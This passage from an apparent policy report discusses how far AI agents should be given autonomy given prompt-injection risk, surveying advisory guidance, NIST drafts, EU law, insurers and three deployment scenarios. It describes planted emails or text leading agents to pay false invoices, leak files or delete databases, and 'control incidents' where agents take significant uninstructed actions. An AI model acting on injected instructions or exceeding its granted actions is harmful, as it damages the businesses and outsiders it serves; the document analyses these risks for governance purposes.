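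Developers also learn things from gradual release that they don't learn from tests, because real attackers try methods that testers never thought of. But this works only if the company detects the attacks that succeed, and the evidence on under-reporting suggests that it would miss many leaks.

Each side can use competitive pressure as an argument. If careful companies hold back, customers may turn to careless ones whose models are far easier to deceive, so a careful company may do more good by competing. But the same pressure also speeds up gradual release, because a company that wants another year of evidence before raising a cap will find it hard to wait while a rival raises its own. A rule that binds every company would remove that problem, but no company can create one alone.

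The dispute over whether to wait for a guarantee is easier to settle for particular permissions than for agents in general. Waiting makes little sense for a hotel booking with a $200 cap, but a lot of sense for actions that could do large, irreversible harm to outsiders. For those actions, the company may only need to wait until it has installed the right rules, which can take weeks. Open-ended work on live systems is the hard case because it offers large benefits, but nobody knows how to write rules that make it safe.

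### What official rules require

The six agencies' guidance comes closest to a general standard for agents. It advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, to increase their autonomy in stages, and to evaluate them continuously to decide when to extend or withdraw that autonomy. Until standards mature, the agencies want organisations to put reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency. The guidance is advisory, so a company can ignore it and let an agent deploy code to live systems without breaking the law by doing so.

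The guidance also sets no maximum attack success rate that an agent must stay below before it gets more autonomy. The agencies say such a limit would be hard to set because current tests can give different results after small changes in wording and capture only part of real conditions. They believe these problems make reliable validation nearly impossible.

NIST is still preparing detailed controls. Its *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* lists planned sets of controls for single agents and for teams of agents. ("Super intelligence" is the term federal agencies must now use for all AI.) By late October 2026, the project had released only an outline for predictive AI, a different kind of system. In November, NIST published a draft of *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2026), which classifies attacks and countermeasures so that later standards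 can use the same terms. The draft is open for comment until 18 December.

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, sets out ten voluntary practices for control incidents, in which agents take significant actions that nobody instructed. The practices include notifying the government and sharing information publicly. The definition leaves out actions that an "adversarial source" directed, so if a planted email makes an agent delete a database, the deletion doesn't count. Ordinary rules on reporting cyberattacks may still apply, but the document does little to create the pooled record that would reveal rare disasters.

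The EU's AI Act, which is binding, requires high-risk systems, such as those that control critical infrastructure or screen job applicants, to allow human oversight and to resist attempts by outsiders to change their behaviour. The Act requires an "appropriate" level of resistance but sets no numerical threshold. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these duties until December 2027 at the latest for most uses. Many agents, including ordinary coding and shopping agents, probably aren't high-risk under the Act.

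European liability law may have more influence on them. *AI-Driven Cyber Risk & Insurance* gives 9 December 2026 as the deadline for EU countries to implement the new Product Liability Directive, which treats software and AI as products. Someone harmed by a defective product won't have to prove that its maker was negligent, and the maker can't reduce its liability by showing that a criminal contributed to the harm. But the directive covers only injuries and damage to private property and data, so a business that pays a false invoice will have to rely on its contract with the vendor.

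| Rule or guidance | Force | Does autonomy depend on measured injection resistance? |
|---|---|---|
| Six agencies' guidance | Advice | No, it depends on the risk of the task |
| NIST's controls for agents | Not yet written | Undecided |
| American incident practices | Voluntary | No |
| EU AI Act | Binding for high-risk systems | No, it requires "appropriate" resistance without a number |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Binding after harm occurs | No |
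| Insurers' AI exclusions | Binding where a policy includes them | No, they depend on whether the company used AI |

In Utah's acne pilot, the AI gets less supervision as it treats more patients, which shows that a regulator can tie autonomy to evidence. That evidence concerns ordinary mistakes rather than deliberate attacks. A similar rule for prompt injection might let an agent pay new suppliers only after independent attackers had failed to hijack it a set number of times, and require a new test whenever the vendor changed the model. Insurers could write that condition into a policy without waiting for a legislature.

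### Three paths

On one path, organisations limit what agents can do on their own. Agents prepare payments, prescriptions and software releases, and people or strict rules control the last step. This keeps losses low but also limits savings, and employees under time pressure keep looking for ways round the controls. An early sign would be large customers refusing autonomy that vendors offer by default. In August 2026, Anthropic planned to make auto mode the default in Claude Code for enterprise customers within about a month. In late October, as it extended the mode to most of its other apps, it was still promising to email enterprise administrators before the change reached them. If many administrators switch auto mode off, organisations are limiting agents where autonomy matters most.

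Companies could also grant agents these powers and accept recurring losses. Agents would pay false invoices and leak some files every year, vendors would patch, and customers would pay for the damage through higher prices. This could work well for capped payments but badly for secrets. A insurance policy that names prompt injection and charges less for tighter permissions or a more robust model would be the sign to look for, because it would mean somebody had collected enough loss data to set a price.

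On the third path, a serious incident is followed by a retreat. One planted text might trigger the same destructive action at hundreds of companies on the same day. Vendors would restore their earlier defaults, insurers would adopt the broadest exclusions, and regulators might ban harmless uses along with dangerous ones. An early sign would be a single injection that worked on many companies' agents within a few days, even if it did no damage. The unauthorised version of the coding agent Cline came fairly close to this.

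Deployment can proceed differently in different domains. Several years of minor mistakes can also lead to a serious incident if they encourage companies to raise their caps.
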